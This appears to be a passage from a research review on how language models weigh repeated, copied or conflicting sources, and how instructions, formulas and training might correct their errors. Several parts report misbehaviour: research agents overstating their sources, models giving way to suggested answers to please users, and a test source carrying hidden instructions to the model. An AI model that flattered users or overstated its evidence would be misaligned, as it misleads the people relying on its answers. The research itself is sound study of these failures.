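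Luna improved slightly at a correlation of 0 but didn't really follow the instruction. The instruction called for an answer different from the prior in 415 cases, and Luna gave the required answer in one of them. The instruction seems only to have made Luna give answers other than the prior slightly more often. Luna's changes at the other correlation levels were small enough to be due to chance.

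The two models that followed the instruction most closely were also the ones whose results worsened the most, so a developer can't tell whether such an instruction helps by checking that the model follows it. Shao and colleagues also tried a gentler note, which stated that copies add nothing, that other reports from one source add an amount that depends on how they arose, and that the model should avoid counting them too much or too little. This note did almost no harm to any of the four models, but it reduced Haiku's error at a correlation of 1 by less than a point.

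### Two papers from one trial

Real documents don't come with a stated correlation. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested whether models keep track of which medical papers come from the same trial. In one case, about the migraine prevention drug erenumab, the researchers first give the model the main report of a trial called STRIVE. They then add either a later analysis of STRIVE, which is not a second independent study, or the report of a separate trial, ARISE.

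They tested each model in two ways, in separate conversations. In the recognition task, the model saw both possible additions and had to pick the one from an independent study. In the aggregation task, it saw one addition and had to judge the combined evidence for the claim and say whether the new paper independently corroborated it.

GPT-5.5 picked the right paper in all 10 recognition attempts for each of three clinical questions. But in the aggregation task, it marked the same-trial paper as independent corroboration in all 5 attempts for each question. It did treat literally repeated passages and empty additions as adding nothing in all 45 attempts across nine questions.

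The evidence is limited. All attempts at a given question used the same input, so the 15 errors amount to only three cases. A more complicated case about a statin gave a similar result, with errors in 4 of 5 attempts.

Krishna and colleagues then labelled each paper with the study it came from and told the models to combine the evidence by trial. They tried this on two further questions, one about early HIV treatment and one about a drug combination for lung cancer. On both, GPT-5.5's errors fell from 4 of 5 attempts to none, and it still credited the independent trial every time. Two small models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B, kept making the error in every attempt.

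GPT-5.5 may have recognised the shared trial but failed to use that knowledge, as Krishna and colleagues suggest. The recognition task makes the problem easier, because the question is directly about independence and the two trials appear side by side. Or GPT-5.5 may have taken "independent corroboration" to mean any new analysis that supports the claim. On one of the three original questions, stating a general rule about papers from the same study removed the error, which fits all of these explanations. The mark doesn't measure how much the extra paper raised the model's confidence.

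### Copied news

News reports often share an origin. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English articles for near-identical text and matched 18.9% of them to an article from another outlet. Of the 150 matched pairs they classified, 52 were the same agency story carried by both outlets, 40 were articles shared between papers with the same owner, and 27 were false matches caused by shared boilerplate such as login pages.

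They then tested whether four models treat copies as confirmation. They wrote 80 false claims about invented people, attributed reports of these claims to invented outlets, and asked the models whether each claim was true. The table shows how often the models accepted the claims.

| What the model saw | Llama 3.2 3B | phi4 14B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
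| Three identical copies | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Three copies, with a note that they are one source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Ten identical copies | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Ten copies, with the same note | 51% | 57% | 20% | 0% |
| Three differently worded reports | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three differently worded reports, with a note that they are rewrites of one story | 57% | 99% | 97% | 36% |

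The models could not have known that these claims were false, and they accepted claims that were true in the researchers' invented world about as often. The percentages therefore measure how easily reports persuaded each model, not how well it detected lies. When the false claims were about real facts, which the models knew something about, three copies raised phi4's acceptance only from 7% to 24%, and Gemini Pro's from 6% to 16%.

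If copies of a report add no evidence, a model should accept the report about as often when it sees three copies as when it sees one. The two Gemini models came close to this. Their increases were small enough to be due to chance, though Flash had little room to increase because it already accepted almost every report after seeing one copy. Llama and phi4 clearly treated the copies as confirmation.

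A model that used the note correctly would accept claims at the same rate as with one report. Llama and phi4 ignored the note, while Gemini Pro accepted 64% of claims with one report and none with three labelled copies. It rejected the true claims as well, so it seems to have treated the note as a warning. The true-or-false format exaggerates this overreaction. When Metales and colleagues allowed "unsure" as an answer, Gemini Pro chose it for 89% of the claims with one report and for all of them with the note, a difference of 11 percentage points instead of 64.

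The models also reacted to surface features. When all three copies came from one outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%, so both relied partly on the number of outlets. Different wording had more effect on Gemini Pro, although a story is easy to reword. Attributing identical text to Reuters, AP and the BBC lowered acceptance to 55% for phi4 and 50% for Gemini Pro, perhaps because rival organisations would not normally publish the same words.

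Software can remove copies before a model reads them. In a simulated stream of news, Metales and colleagues showed the models only one report from each group of detected copies. The models then accepted 10 to 24 percentage points fewer of the copied false claims and at most about 4 points fewer of the true ones. But the text-matching software detected none of 600 articles that language models had reworded. Another test checked how many of the names, dates and figures in a later article were new. It caught 91% of the rewrites by phi4 and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 independent reports. However, it recognised only 11 of 63 pairs in which journalists had drawn on the same source, because journalists usually add details of their own.

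### Repetition against separate support

A copy might persuade a model because it looks like another source, or simply because the claim is repeated. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, separated these explanations using 13 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They showed each model two tables that disagreed about a fictional person, building or event, and measured the probability it gave to each version. Most models favoured government agencies and newspapers over individuals and social media users. They then set one government table against a social media claim, which they presented in three ways.

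| How the social media claim appeared | Average shift towards it |
|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two users | 34 points |
| One table naming both users | 6 points |
| Two identical tables from the same user | 30 points |

Repeated text reversed the 13 models' preference for the government source, while naming a second user barely affected it. This is nearly the opposite of how a model that counted sources would behave. It would ignore a user who repeated the same table, and would respond equally to two users whether or not they shared one. When Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess credibility and not be influenced by repetition, the effect of repetition shrank, but usually not enough to restore the original preference. The models had to choose without any written reasoning, so models that reason first might do better.

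Paraphrases of a single document can even sway models more than distinct documents do. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, Naphade (2026) built GroupQA, a dataset of 1,635 controversial yes/no questions and 15,058 web documents that argued for one answer or the other. For 200 of the questions, he gave models up to ten documents that opposed their initial answer, either distinct documents or paraphrases of a single one. The table shows how often the models changed their answers.

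| Model | Distinct documents | Paraphrases of one document |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 68% | 77% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 64% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63% | 70% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67% | 74% |

With 200 questions, a gap of 6 or 7 points could be chance for any one model, but all four models' gaps are in the same direction. A GPT-4o model wrote the paraphrases, which may have been clearer than text from the web. Clarity can't fully explain the gap, at least for Llama, because distinct documents persuaded it more often than paraphrases when there were only one or two. Paraphrases became more persuasive than distinct documents only as the number of documents grew, which suggests that repetition itself had an effect.

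The effect was weaker when the model had already seen a document on each side. Llama then responded more to distinct documents than to paraphrases, though some smaller models still favoured paraphrases. Repetition may therefore mislead a model less when it also has a dissenting report. But in the experiment by Schuster and colleagues, the models also saw the opposing claim and still favoured the repeated one.

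Naphade also found that when the evidence was balanced, models kept their initial answer more often if the document supporting it came first. The difference was small for Llama, at 3.5 percentage points. Carletti and colleagues found that small models favoured whichever source came last, so the direction of the order effect probably depends on the model and the task.

### Why the results differ so much

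Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did so well partly because the prompt gave them a, e and the correlation. In a follow-up, Shao and colleagues withheld these numbers and described the dependence only in words, using four levels. Opus then matched the full-information answer in 319 of 998 cases and GPT-6.1 Sol in 435, whereas both had matched it in all 998 before. They couldn't be expected to match it every time without the numbers, and their weights were still reasonable. At a correlation of 0.3, for example, Opus gave three agreeing reports a weight of 1.86 instead of 1.70. But even these prompts stated which source each report came from, which a reader of four news articles has to work out.

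More capable models seem better at noticing when reports share an origin, though the evidence is uneven. *LaunderBench* (2026) tests whether models can label each link in a chain of reports as direct observation, testimony or hearsay. Four of the twelve models made no mistakes, while others labelled relayed reports as first-hand. GPT-4o-mini did so for 41 of 60 relayed reports, even when the prompt spelled out the chain. Kawada and Kellis infer from their experiments with repeated messages that most models are sensitive to at least some kinds of source dependence.

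Recognising the origin isn't enough, however. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model than phi4 or Llama 3.2, identified the independent trial every time and still miscounted. *LaunderBench* accordingly treats reading where a claim came from and deciding what answer that justifies as separate abilities. Opus and Sol got near-perfect results on a task where the prompt stated the origins and the only problem was how to weigh them. This shows that they can do the calculation, but not that they would do it unprompted while summarising a stack of articles. None of these experiments gave either model ordinary articles with an unstated common origin.

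A model can also discount reports too much. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026), which trains models using records of where reports came from, points out that treating a relayed report as a new observation counts the same evidence twice, while treating a new observation as a relayed report discards evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro made something like the second mistake when it accepted none of the claims presented as identical copies with a note saying they had one source. So did Opus when it followed the instruction to count each source once. Both behaviors would score well on a test that used only copied reports.

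Shared origins are hardest to notice when no source has copied another. Kawada and Kellis warn that three AI agents that share a model family, a set of documents or a tool may provide much less information than three independent sources would. They also found that models adopt a source's error more readily when they already find it plausible. Agents built on the same model probably find the same wrong answers plausible, so they could agree on an error even if each worked alone and used its own words. To discount their agreement correctly, a model would need to know how each agent reached its answer.

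## Why would a model favour the middle, or fail to?

No single cause explains the results so far, because models sometimes hedge, more often pick a side, and sometimes don't mention the conflict. At least four causes are possible: training on human approval, developers' written rules about balance, a tendency to accept whatever is in the input, and uncertainty about what the user wants the answer for. Researchers have directly measured the tendency to accept supplied answers, but not with sources that contradict each other. The evidence on approval is indirect, and the other two explanations are conjecture.

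### Training on human approval

Developers usually train assistants partly on people's preferences. People compare answers to the same request, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which answers they prefer. The developer then trains the assistant to give answers that the reward model scores highly. If people like balanced answers, an assistant may learn to give balanced answers even when the evidence favours one side.

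Stray and colleagues' study of political neutrality shows how strong this incentive could be. They define a neutral answer as one that wins as much approval as possible from both sides of an issue while keeping the two sides' approval equal. The table shows average approval, on a scale from 0 to 1, for answers that GPT-5.4 wrote on 20 issues. The last column is the average for an audience split evenly between the two sides.

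| Type of answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Even mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Takes the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| The model's default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| One paragraph for each side | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Balanced answers do best with a mixed audience. Taking the user's side scores about 0.06 higher than a balanced answer if the assistant has guessed the side correctly, and about 0.21 lower if it has guessed wrong. Taking a side therefore scores better on average only if the assistant is at least 0.21/(0.06 + 0.21) = 78% sure which side the user is on. Approval training would then teach a model to give balanced answers when it doesn't know the user's views and to agree with users who have revealed them.

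Participants also complained more often about one-sidedness than about false balance. They explained their ratings in their own words, and a language model sorted the reasons. Participants complained of one-sidedness in 49% of the default answers they strongly disliked, and of false balance in 6%. For the strongly disliked balanced answers, the figures were 45% and 10%, even though each of these answers gave both sides a paragraph. One participant objected that on school vouchers there were "not two sides of this coin". But people strongly disliked only 4% of the balanced answers, compared with 14% of the one-sided ones, so a model trained on these ratings would seldom be penalised for false balance.

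Stray and colleagues didn't train a model on the ratings. They expect that people would object to misleading arguments and so push answers towards accuracy, but they leave this question to future work.

### Raters who prefer confidence

On factual questions, training for approval may favour firm answers instead. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou and colleagues, 2024) reported that the people whose preferences were used in training were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng and colleagues, 2024) found that reward models gave higher scores to answers that stated high confidence, regardless of their quality. Both biases would lead models to hedge less and to state conclusions more firmly than their evidence allows.

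The newer evidence is less direct. The research agents that overstated their sources behaved as this explanation predicts, but possibly for other reasons, such as not opening the pages they cited. People also don't always reward confidence. In the study by Stray and colleagues, people complained that 14% of the default answers they strongly disliked presented debatable claims as certain, more than twice the share they criticised for false balance.

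If raters want balance on values and confidence on facts, a model trained to please them should hedge about politics and overstate scientific findings. Some of the earlier results fit this. Claude Opus 4 often declined to take a position on gun control, and models usually described medical studies' findings too definitely. But neither preference explains why Gemini 2.5 Flash hedged on factual questions with settled answers.

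Users may also approve more of answers that match what they already believe. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked six older models about 6,000 questions, roughly half of which had a correct answer. They then repeated each question with a suggested answer that differed from the model's first answer and from the correct one, if there was one. The suggestion came either from the user or from "a Stanford professor". The table shows how often three of the models dropped a correct answer for the suggested one.

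| Model | User's suggestion, no written reasoning | User's suggestion, with reasoning | Professor's suggestion, no written reasoning | Professor's suggestion, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 5% | 1% | 22% | 12% |
| GPT-3.5 | 32% | 24% | 77% | 44% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 17% | 16% | 25% |

Reasoning reduced the effect in most cases, though not for Claude on these questions. Models gave way more often on questions without a correct answer. Because the models had to pick one of the listed options, this is evidence that they adopt other people's answers, not that they compromise. The experiment also didn't vary how the models were trained, so it can't show that approval was the cause.

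### Developers' rules about balance

A model might also favour the middle because its developer asked for balance. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave. An earlier version, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook*, told models to focus on factual accuracy and described the aim as "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources". OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* encourages thoughtful answers on politically or culturally sensitive questions "without promoting any particular agenda". The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to limit the harm from factual mistakes, such as a wrong dose of a medicine.

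The rule about viewpoints doesn't call for false balance if a model follows it exactly. Reliable sources support several significant views on carbon taxes, so a model should describe them. The claim that climate change isn't happening has no such support, so the rule doesn't require a model to give it equal space. But the model has to judge which viewpoints are significant and which sources are reliable. If it mistakes a factual dispute for a clash of viewpoints, it may give a weak study the same weight as a strong one.

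Under Anthropic's constitution, a model should be factually accurate and offer several perspectives where there is no consensus. Offering several perspectives works well for contested values, but when two trials disagree and experts have not reached a consensus, this guidance could lead a model to describe two perspectives instead of giving the larger trial more weight.

Such rules can affect a model's behaviour directly. Anthropic says it uses the constitution at various stages of training, and that Claude uses it to write example conversations and rank possible responses. The company prefers to explain its reasons rather than give fixed rules, partly because a model can apply a rule badly in a situation nobody foresaw. For example, a model might apply a rule about political balance to a question about drug doses.

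Neither company presents its document as a description of what its models do. Anthropic warns that Claude's answers may fall short of the constitution. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call OpenAI's document a "north star" and introduce tests of how well models follow it. To find out whether the rules cause split-the-difference bias, a developer would have to train two otherwise identical models, one with the rules and one without, and give both the same conflicting evidence.

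### Accepting whatever the input supplies

Kawada and Kellis, who found that models keep too little of their initial preference when a tool or user proposes an answer, offer a more precise explanation. They describe how the proposal changes the model's preferences with a formula that compares the proposed answer with any other:

final log-odds = prior weight × initial log-odds + evidence shift

The prior weight is the share of its initial log-odds that the model keeps, which is 1 under Bayes' rule. The evidence shift is the change in log-odds towards the proposed answer. For a Bayesian, this shift depends on how reliable the source is and how likely it would be to propose that particular answer by mistake.

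In one of their examples, a calculator reports 137 for 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127. Suppose the model initially gives 127 a thousand times the probability of 137. The calculator is right 90% of the time, and its errors are spread evenly over 100 wrong numbers. The report of 137 then multiplies the odds of 137 against 127 by 0.9/0.001 = 900. A Bayesian would still favour 127, by 1,000 to 900. With a prior weight of 0.65, the initial odds of 1,000 to 1 shrink to about 90 to 1, and the model favours 137 by 10 to 1. With a prior weight of 0.20, they shrink to about 4 to 1, and the model favours 137 by more than 200 to 1.

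Kawada and Kellis measured the prior weights of nine open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. They showed each model several wrong answers to the same problem, some of which it had found more plausible than others. If one wrong answer starts a unit of log-odds further behind the correct answer than another does, it should also finish a unit further behind. In these models it finished only 0.20 to 0.65 units further behind, which is the range of their prior weights.

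Part of this shortfall could be reasonable. If a source tends to make the same mistakes as the model, a Bayesian would discount its report of a plausible wrong answer. But this should apply more to people than to calculators, and the results went the other way. Prior weights were between 0 and 0.44 when a tool proposed the answer, compared with 0.30 to 0.85 when a user did. Models also accepted a wrong answer more often when the user wrote that a calculator had shown it than when the user wrote that they believed it, by a median of 18 percentage points.

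Whether a model accepts a number can depend on the number's stated source, so models don't simply repeat the last number they read. When Kawada and Kellis attributed the number to an unrelated problem, one Llama model's acceptance of it fell from 86% to 33%. Accepting supplied answers can also help. A wrong answer close to the truth raised models' success rate from 0.4% to 16% on problems they almost never solved alone, but lowered it from 100% to 41% on problems they always solved alone.

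### Adopting an answer the model has rejected

Kawada and Kellis tested twelve models on logic puzzles in which the solver has to mark a list of variables true or false so that every condition holds. These puzzles are hard to solve, but a proposed solution is easy to check. The researchers showed the models proposed solutions that broke at least one condition and, in separate conversations, asked them either to solve the puzzle or to say whether the solution was valid. When the models could write out their working, eleven of the twelve rejected at least 90% of the invalid solutions. But when asked to solve the puzzles, the models adopted 93% to 100% of the proposed solutions that they had rejected. Qwen3-32B, which rejected every invalid solution when checking, adopted all of them when solving.

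This result resembles the workplace experiment in which models spotted impossible statistics but still relied on them. The result doesn't show that the models knowingly gave wrong answers, because a model that answers at once may never carry out the check. Ten of the twelve models did no better than chance at judging the solutions when they had to give a one-word verdict without any working.

Similar tests on scientific problems support this reading. Ten of the twelve models wrote very little before answering, although they had room for thousands of words. Gemma 4 31B, the exception, adopted wrong answers 45% of the time when its working was shortest and 21% when it was longest. On a simple task about DNA sequences, where checking took the least effort, models were also less likely to use an answer they had correctly rejected.

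### How accepting everything can look like compromise

A low prior weight has a larger effect when there are several sources, because in the formula each new message shrinks the effect of everything before it, including earlier messages. With a prior weight of 0.4, an initial preference of 1,000 to 1 falls to 16 to 1 after one message and 3 to 1 after two. Kawada and Kellis tested pairs of messages and found that later ones counted for more, though by less than the formula implies.

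They didn't test how models compromise between conflicting sources, but the formula predicts that a model will choose one answer, usually the later one. Suppose one message proposes 40 and the next proposes 80, each multiplies the odds of its number by 900, and the model initially had no preference between them. With a prior weight of 0.4, the second message reduces the effect of the first from 900 to about 15, so the model favours 80 by about 60 to 1. Neither message raises the odds of the midpoint, 60, because neither proposed it.

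The results could still look like compromise if an experimenter averages the answers from both orders of the sources. A model that reasons before answering might also treat both figures as evidence and average them, giving little weight to the answer it would have produced without the sources. If it would have correctly answered 30 but instead answered 60, midway between the sources, this would look like an even compromise, but the main mistake would be abandoning 30.

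### Not knowing what the answer is for

A middle answer can limit the error when the assistant doesn't know what the user needs the answer for. Suppose one forecast puts attendance at a village fair at 400 and another at 800. A caterer worried about running out of food may want to plan for 800, while a stallholder may want to know whether she can count on more than 400. An answer of 600 is 200 away from the figure either of them needs, while choosing one forecast risks being 400 away.

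This protection adds a lot to the average error when one forecast is much more credible. If the true figure is 400 with a probability of 0.9 and 800 otherwise, an answer of 400 is off by 40 on average and an answer of 600 is off by 200. As with the antidote order, the best number depends on how much harm each kind of error does, so it helps to know what the number is for. OpenAI's Model Spec advises models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's goals, and to ask clarifying questions where appropriate. The assistant could also give both forecasts and say which purpose each one suits.

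Whether models give middle answers for this reason is unknown. If they do, a user who states a purpose should get fewer of them, even when the sources stay the same.

### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts that a different change would make middle answers rarer.

| Explanation | Change that should make middle answers rarer | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Approval from a divided audience | The user reveals a view | Mixed: models often adopt a suggested answer, but one small model asserted the climate consensus more often to sceptics |
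| Rules about balance | The developer trains a copy of the model without them | Conjecture |
| Accepting whatever is supplied | The model works out its own answer before using the sources | Longer working went with less acceptance in one model, but only for single proposed answers |
| Unknown purpose | The user states the purpose | Conjecture |

A user's reason for asking is easy to confuse with her view, because people often reveal a view when they explain why they are asking. For example, a user might write that she needs the figure to argue against a new drug. To separate the two, an experimenter would need purposes that don't favour either source, such as setting a budget or choosing a safety margin.

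## Can instructions, outside calculation or training correct it?

A developer who wants an assistant to weigh its sources better can give the model instructions, use a formula to do the weighing, or change how the model learns. Instructions are the easiest option but the least predictable, because models make different mistakes and a rule that corrects one model can make another's errors worse. Telling models to count each source once helped one model and harmed two better ones. Labelling papers by trial helped GPT-5.5 but not two small models. The checklist for impossible statistics made two of six models trust those statistics more.

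An instruction can also create the bias it is meant to prevent. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) wanted to protect search assistants from people who flood a document collection with accurate articles that all take one side. They added such articles on 210 controversial questions. When these articles made up about 19% of the documents on an average topic, the answers of all four models they tested shifted towards the favoured side. Their remedy is a filter between the search engine and the model. A small classifier labels each retrieved document as for, against or neutral. The filter then passes on two for, two against and one neutral, and a prompt warns the model against bias.

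A judge model scored each answer +1 if it supported the proposition, −1 if it opposed it and 0 if it was neutral. The filter moved the average score 0.11 to 0.35 closer to 0, depending on how many articles Yang and colleagues had added and on which side. They left refusals out of the average because a model that refused more often would otherwise have looked more balanced. The average can still be 0 when the answers are one-sided, if half support the proposition and half oppose it.

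Yang and colleagues restrict the method to questions without an accepted answer, where it makes sense. On a factual question, it would create false balance. Suppose ten independent studies, each right 75% of the time, split eight to two in favour of a claim that started at even odds. The odds of the claim are then 3⁶, or 729 to 1. If the filter passes on only two studies from each side, the evidence that reaches the model leaves the odds even, and careful reasoning can't recover what the filter removed. Anyone who uses such a filter therefore has to separate factual questions from the rest first, which is easy to get wrong, as with the question about paracetamol.

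### Reading with a model, combining with a formula

In another approach, the model reads each source separately and records what it found, and a fixed formula combines the records. Wu (2026) argues in *Split the Labor* that reading requires flexibility and context, while combining requires arithmetic that works the same way every time and allows "no conclusion" as a result. In Wu's design, each record contains the conclusion the source supports, a reliability grade, the reason for the reading, and where it came from. The grade depends on observable features, such as the source's length, because models' own statements of confidence are often inaccurate.

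The choice of formula matters a great deal. Many systems add up the weights of the sources that assert a claim and accept it if the total reaches a threshold. Wu shows that this goes wrong when the number of sources varies, and calls the error count-scale drift. In one example, a claim has a prior probability of 0.2, so its odds are 1 to 4. Each source asserts the claim 90% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. Each source that asserts the claim multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.2 = 4.5, and each source that doesn't divides them by 0.8/0.1 = 8.

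| Sources read | Sources asserting the claim | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | ¼ × 4.5² ÷ 8 = 0.63 | 39% |
| 6 | 2 | ¼ × 4.5² ÷ 8⁴ = 0.0012 | 0.1% |

Both cases have two votes, so a rule that requires two votes accepts the claim in both. As the system reads more sources, the rule accepts claims on weaker and weaker evidence. Better readers make this drift worse, because their silence is stronger evidence against the claim. The drift disappears if silence isn't evidence either way, as when a web page is about another subject.

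The correction is to add the log-likelihood ratios, as Bayes' rule requires, and apply the threshold to the posterior. When sources share an origin, Wu uses the earlier formula to calculate how many independent sources they are worth, and scales down their total evidence to match. Three outlets that repeat one agency therefore count as one source, and an equally reliable denial brings the probability back to 0.5. Wu acknowledges that the discount is approximate for correlations between 0 and 1.

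Wu derived this formula but did not test it. The system Wu tested uses hand-set weights to combine its readings of a case's records and work out why the case ended as it did. When the model read each record separately, 82% of the reasons it gave were correct, compared with 65% when it read all the records at once. But it found only 46% of the true reasons, compared with 61% when it read them all at once. After a fallback for missing answers was added, the two approaches scored the same on a measure that combines both kinds of error. The test covered only 33 cases, so the differences are uncertain.

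Reading the sources separately also makes it harder for the model to compare them. A reader has to look at both drug trials together to discover that the smaller one showed a larger benefit because it enrolled only severe cases. Wu recommends giving a model all the sources at once when they are few, similar and uncontested.

*CoVer* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a cruder formula to check social media posts. A model decides whether each piece of evidence supports or refutes the post and rates its quality from 0 to 1. The system then adds up the ratings on each side, without correcting for items that copy one another. The side with the larger total wins, though a post must pass some further checks before the system accepts it as supported. Ten weak items against a post, rated 0.3 each, therefore outweigh two strong ones in its favour, rated 0.9 each.

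*CoVer* reached 86% accuracy on posts that had attracted conflicting notes from users. A system that always answered "refuted" would do nearly as well, because that was the right answer for 81% of the posts in the full dataset. The average of *CoVer*'s accuracy on supported posts and its accuracy on refuted posts was 64.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

### Fitting the weights to past results

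When a system has a long record of its sources' performance, it can learn how much weight to give each one. Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, tried this with forecasts by 70 language models on a public set of questions about future events. They sorted the models into 16 overlapping groups whose members had all answered at least 1,000 of the same yes/no questions. In each group, they checked whether any two weaker models could together match the most accurate one. They fitted the weights on half the questions and tested them on the other half.

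| How the two forecasts become one | Pairs at least as accurate as the group's best model | Pairs at least as accurate as both of their members |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool, fitted weights | 28.1% | 95.7% |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 6.2% | 65.7% |
| Logarithmic pool, fitted weights | 7.5% | 91.2% |
| Logarithmic pool, equal weights | 4.6% | 61.5% |

Fitting the weights clearly helped, despite the finding that plain averages are hard to beat. The amount of data probably explains the difference. By Elliott and Liao's formula, learning from 500 past questions how to divide the weight between two forecasters adds only about 0.2% to the expected squared error, so even a small improvement in the weights is enough to lower the error overall. Peng and colleagues also let the weights add up to more or less than one. A total below one lowers every forecast, which helps if models overestimate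 how often things happen. However, they found that correcting each model separately could not generally explain the gains.

The fitted weights may look slightly better than they are, because some questions were related and the main test could put related questions in different halves. Adding more models helped little. With fitted linear weights, at least one pair of weaker models matched the best model in 11 of the 16 groups, at least one trio did so in 12, and at least one set of five did so in 11.

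This approach suits a service that consults the same forecasters every day. It doesn't help an assistant comparing two unfamiliar drug trials, because nobody has a record of a thousand earlier results from those two research teams.

### Judging sources by how they agree

Without a record, a system can try to judge sources from the documents it has. Jiang, Feng and Mehta (2025), in *Incentive-Aligned Multi-Source LLM Summaries*, developed a method that drops unreliable sources before the model writes its summary:

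1. The system splits the sources at random into two groups.
2. A model drafts a summary of one group and breaks it into separate claims.
3. The model checks whether each source in the other group supports, contradicts or ignores each claim. The groups then swap roles, so no source helps to write the claims that decide its own score.
4. Each source gets a score for agreeing with the others. The system drops sources with low scores and summarises the rest.

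The score is the rate at which two sources agree about the same claim, minus the rate at which their answers match on different claims. If half the claims are true, two careful sources agree on every claim, but their answers to different claims match only about half the time, so they score about 0.5. Two sources that call every claim false also agree on every claim, but their answers to different claims always match too, so they score 0. When Jiang and colleagues added four sources that called every claim false, simple majority scoring rewarded those four and ranked a malicious source above the truthful ones, while their own score kept the sources in the right order.

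They tested the method on questions with known answers. For each question, they wrote four reliable documents, a very brief correct one and two wrong ones, one with hidden instructions to the model. The table shows how often the final summary gave the correct answer on two sets of questions.

| Method | Natural Questions | ClashEval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summary | 25.1% | 15.6% |
| Prompt to include only what most sources support | 27.5% | 30.2% |
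| Second summary, using only claims that most sources support | 38.6% | 38.4% |
| Dropping sources with low scores | 72.3% | 77.1% |

The improvement is large and costs about 7 cents per question. But the method assumes that sources err independently, and the test could not show what happens when they don't. The four reliable documents were paraphrases of one reference answer, so the method favored copies that agreed with one another and happened to be right. If three outlets repeated a false agency report and one source denied it after its own inquiries, the method would probably drop the denial because the other three agreed. The summary would then present the agency's story with no sign of a conflict.

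### What different rewards teach

A formula needs someone to supply its inputs, so training is appealing if it can teach a model to judge the sources and combine them itself. What the model learns depends on the reward. A proper scoring rule is a score for probability forecasts that is best, on average, when the forecaster reports its true belief. The Brier score is one example. If the true probability of a claim is p and a model answers q, the expected squared error is

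p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the answer, and the second is zero only when q equals p. In the minister's resignation example, where three outlets repeat one agency and a fourth source denies the story, p is 0.5. An answer of 0.5 gets a penalty of 0.25. An answer of 0.94 gets a penalty of 0.004 if the minister did resign and 0.88 if he didn't, which averages 0.44. If the three outlets had made separate inquiries, p would be 0.94, and the average penalty would be 0.25 for answering 0.5 and 0.06 for answering 0.94. Whether a middle answer or a bold one gets the lower average penalty therefore depends on p.

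Other rewards favour different answers.

| What earns the reward | Best answer if the outlets share an agency (correct: 0.5) | Best answer if they inquired separately (correct: 0.94) |
|---|---|---|
| Sounding balanced | Equal space for both sides | Equal space for both sides |
| Matching a reference summary | Whatever the reference says | Whatever the reference says |
| Picking the right side | Either side | "He resigned", with complete confidence |
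| A low Brier score | 0.5 | 0.94 |

A reward for sounding balanced teaches a model to ignore the difference between the two cases. A reward for matching a reference summary teaches it the summary writer's judgment, including any double counting. If that reward measures similarity of wording, a summary can score well despite reaching the wrong conclusion. A reward for picking the right side encourages accuracy but also overconfidence. Suppose a model's reward is the probability it gave to the side that turns out to be right. If a claim has a 0.6 probability of being true, a model that answers 0.6 gets an average reward of 0.52, while one that answers 1 gets 0.60.

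Rewards for correct answers are nevertheless common. *ReCon* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program can check the model's answer, as a standard approach to conflicts between documents and to conflicts between a document and the model's memory. It notes that existing methods usually assume only one type of conflict. When training includes both, the type whose rewards vary more has more influence on what the model learns, and the other lags behind. *ReCon* measures this imbalance at each step and draws extra examples of the lagging type, which improved performance and made it more even across the two types. But if the check covers only the final answer, this training can't teach a model what to do when the evidence is balanced, because one side always counts as correct.

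### Good guesses can teach more than right answers

Training on real outcomes gives a noisy signal, even with a proper scoring rule. When the minister resigns, a model that answered 0.94 scores better than one that correctly answered 0.5. The correct answer scores best only on average, over many similar cases. Where someone can calculate the correct probability, training on it instead of the outcome removes this noise.

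Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that a related idea works well. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a simulated user, then learns which flight the user wanted. The user has hidden preferences about departure time, duration, stops and price. An ideal Bayesian program starts with 624 possible sets of preferences and updates their probabilities after every choice.

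Three small models were trained in two ways. Some copies learned from an assistant that always recommended the flight the user wanted. Others learned from the Bayesian program, whose early recommendations were often wrong. The table shows accuracy after the fifth round, when the Bayesian program reached 81%. Picking at random would give 33%, and human participants reached 47% on a subset of the users.

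| Model | Untrained | Trained on the right answers | Trained on the Bayesian program's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

Training on the right answers probably helped less because no assistant could have worked them out in the early rounds. A model that learns to give them also learns to be sure of things the evidence doesn't settle. The program's guesses show what a reasoner should conclude from the evidence available at the time.

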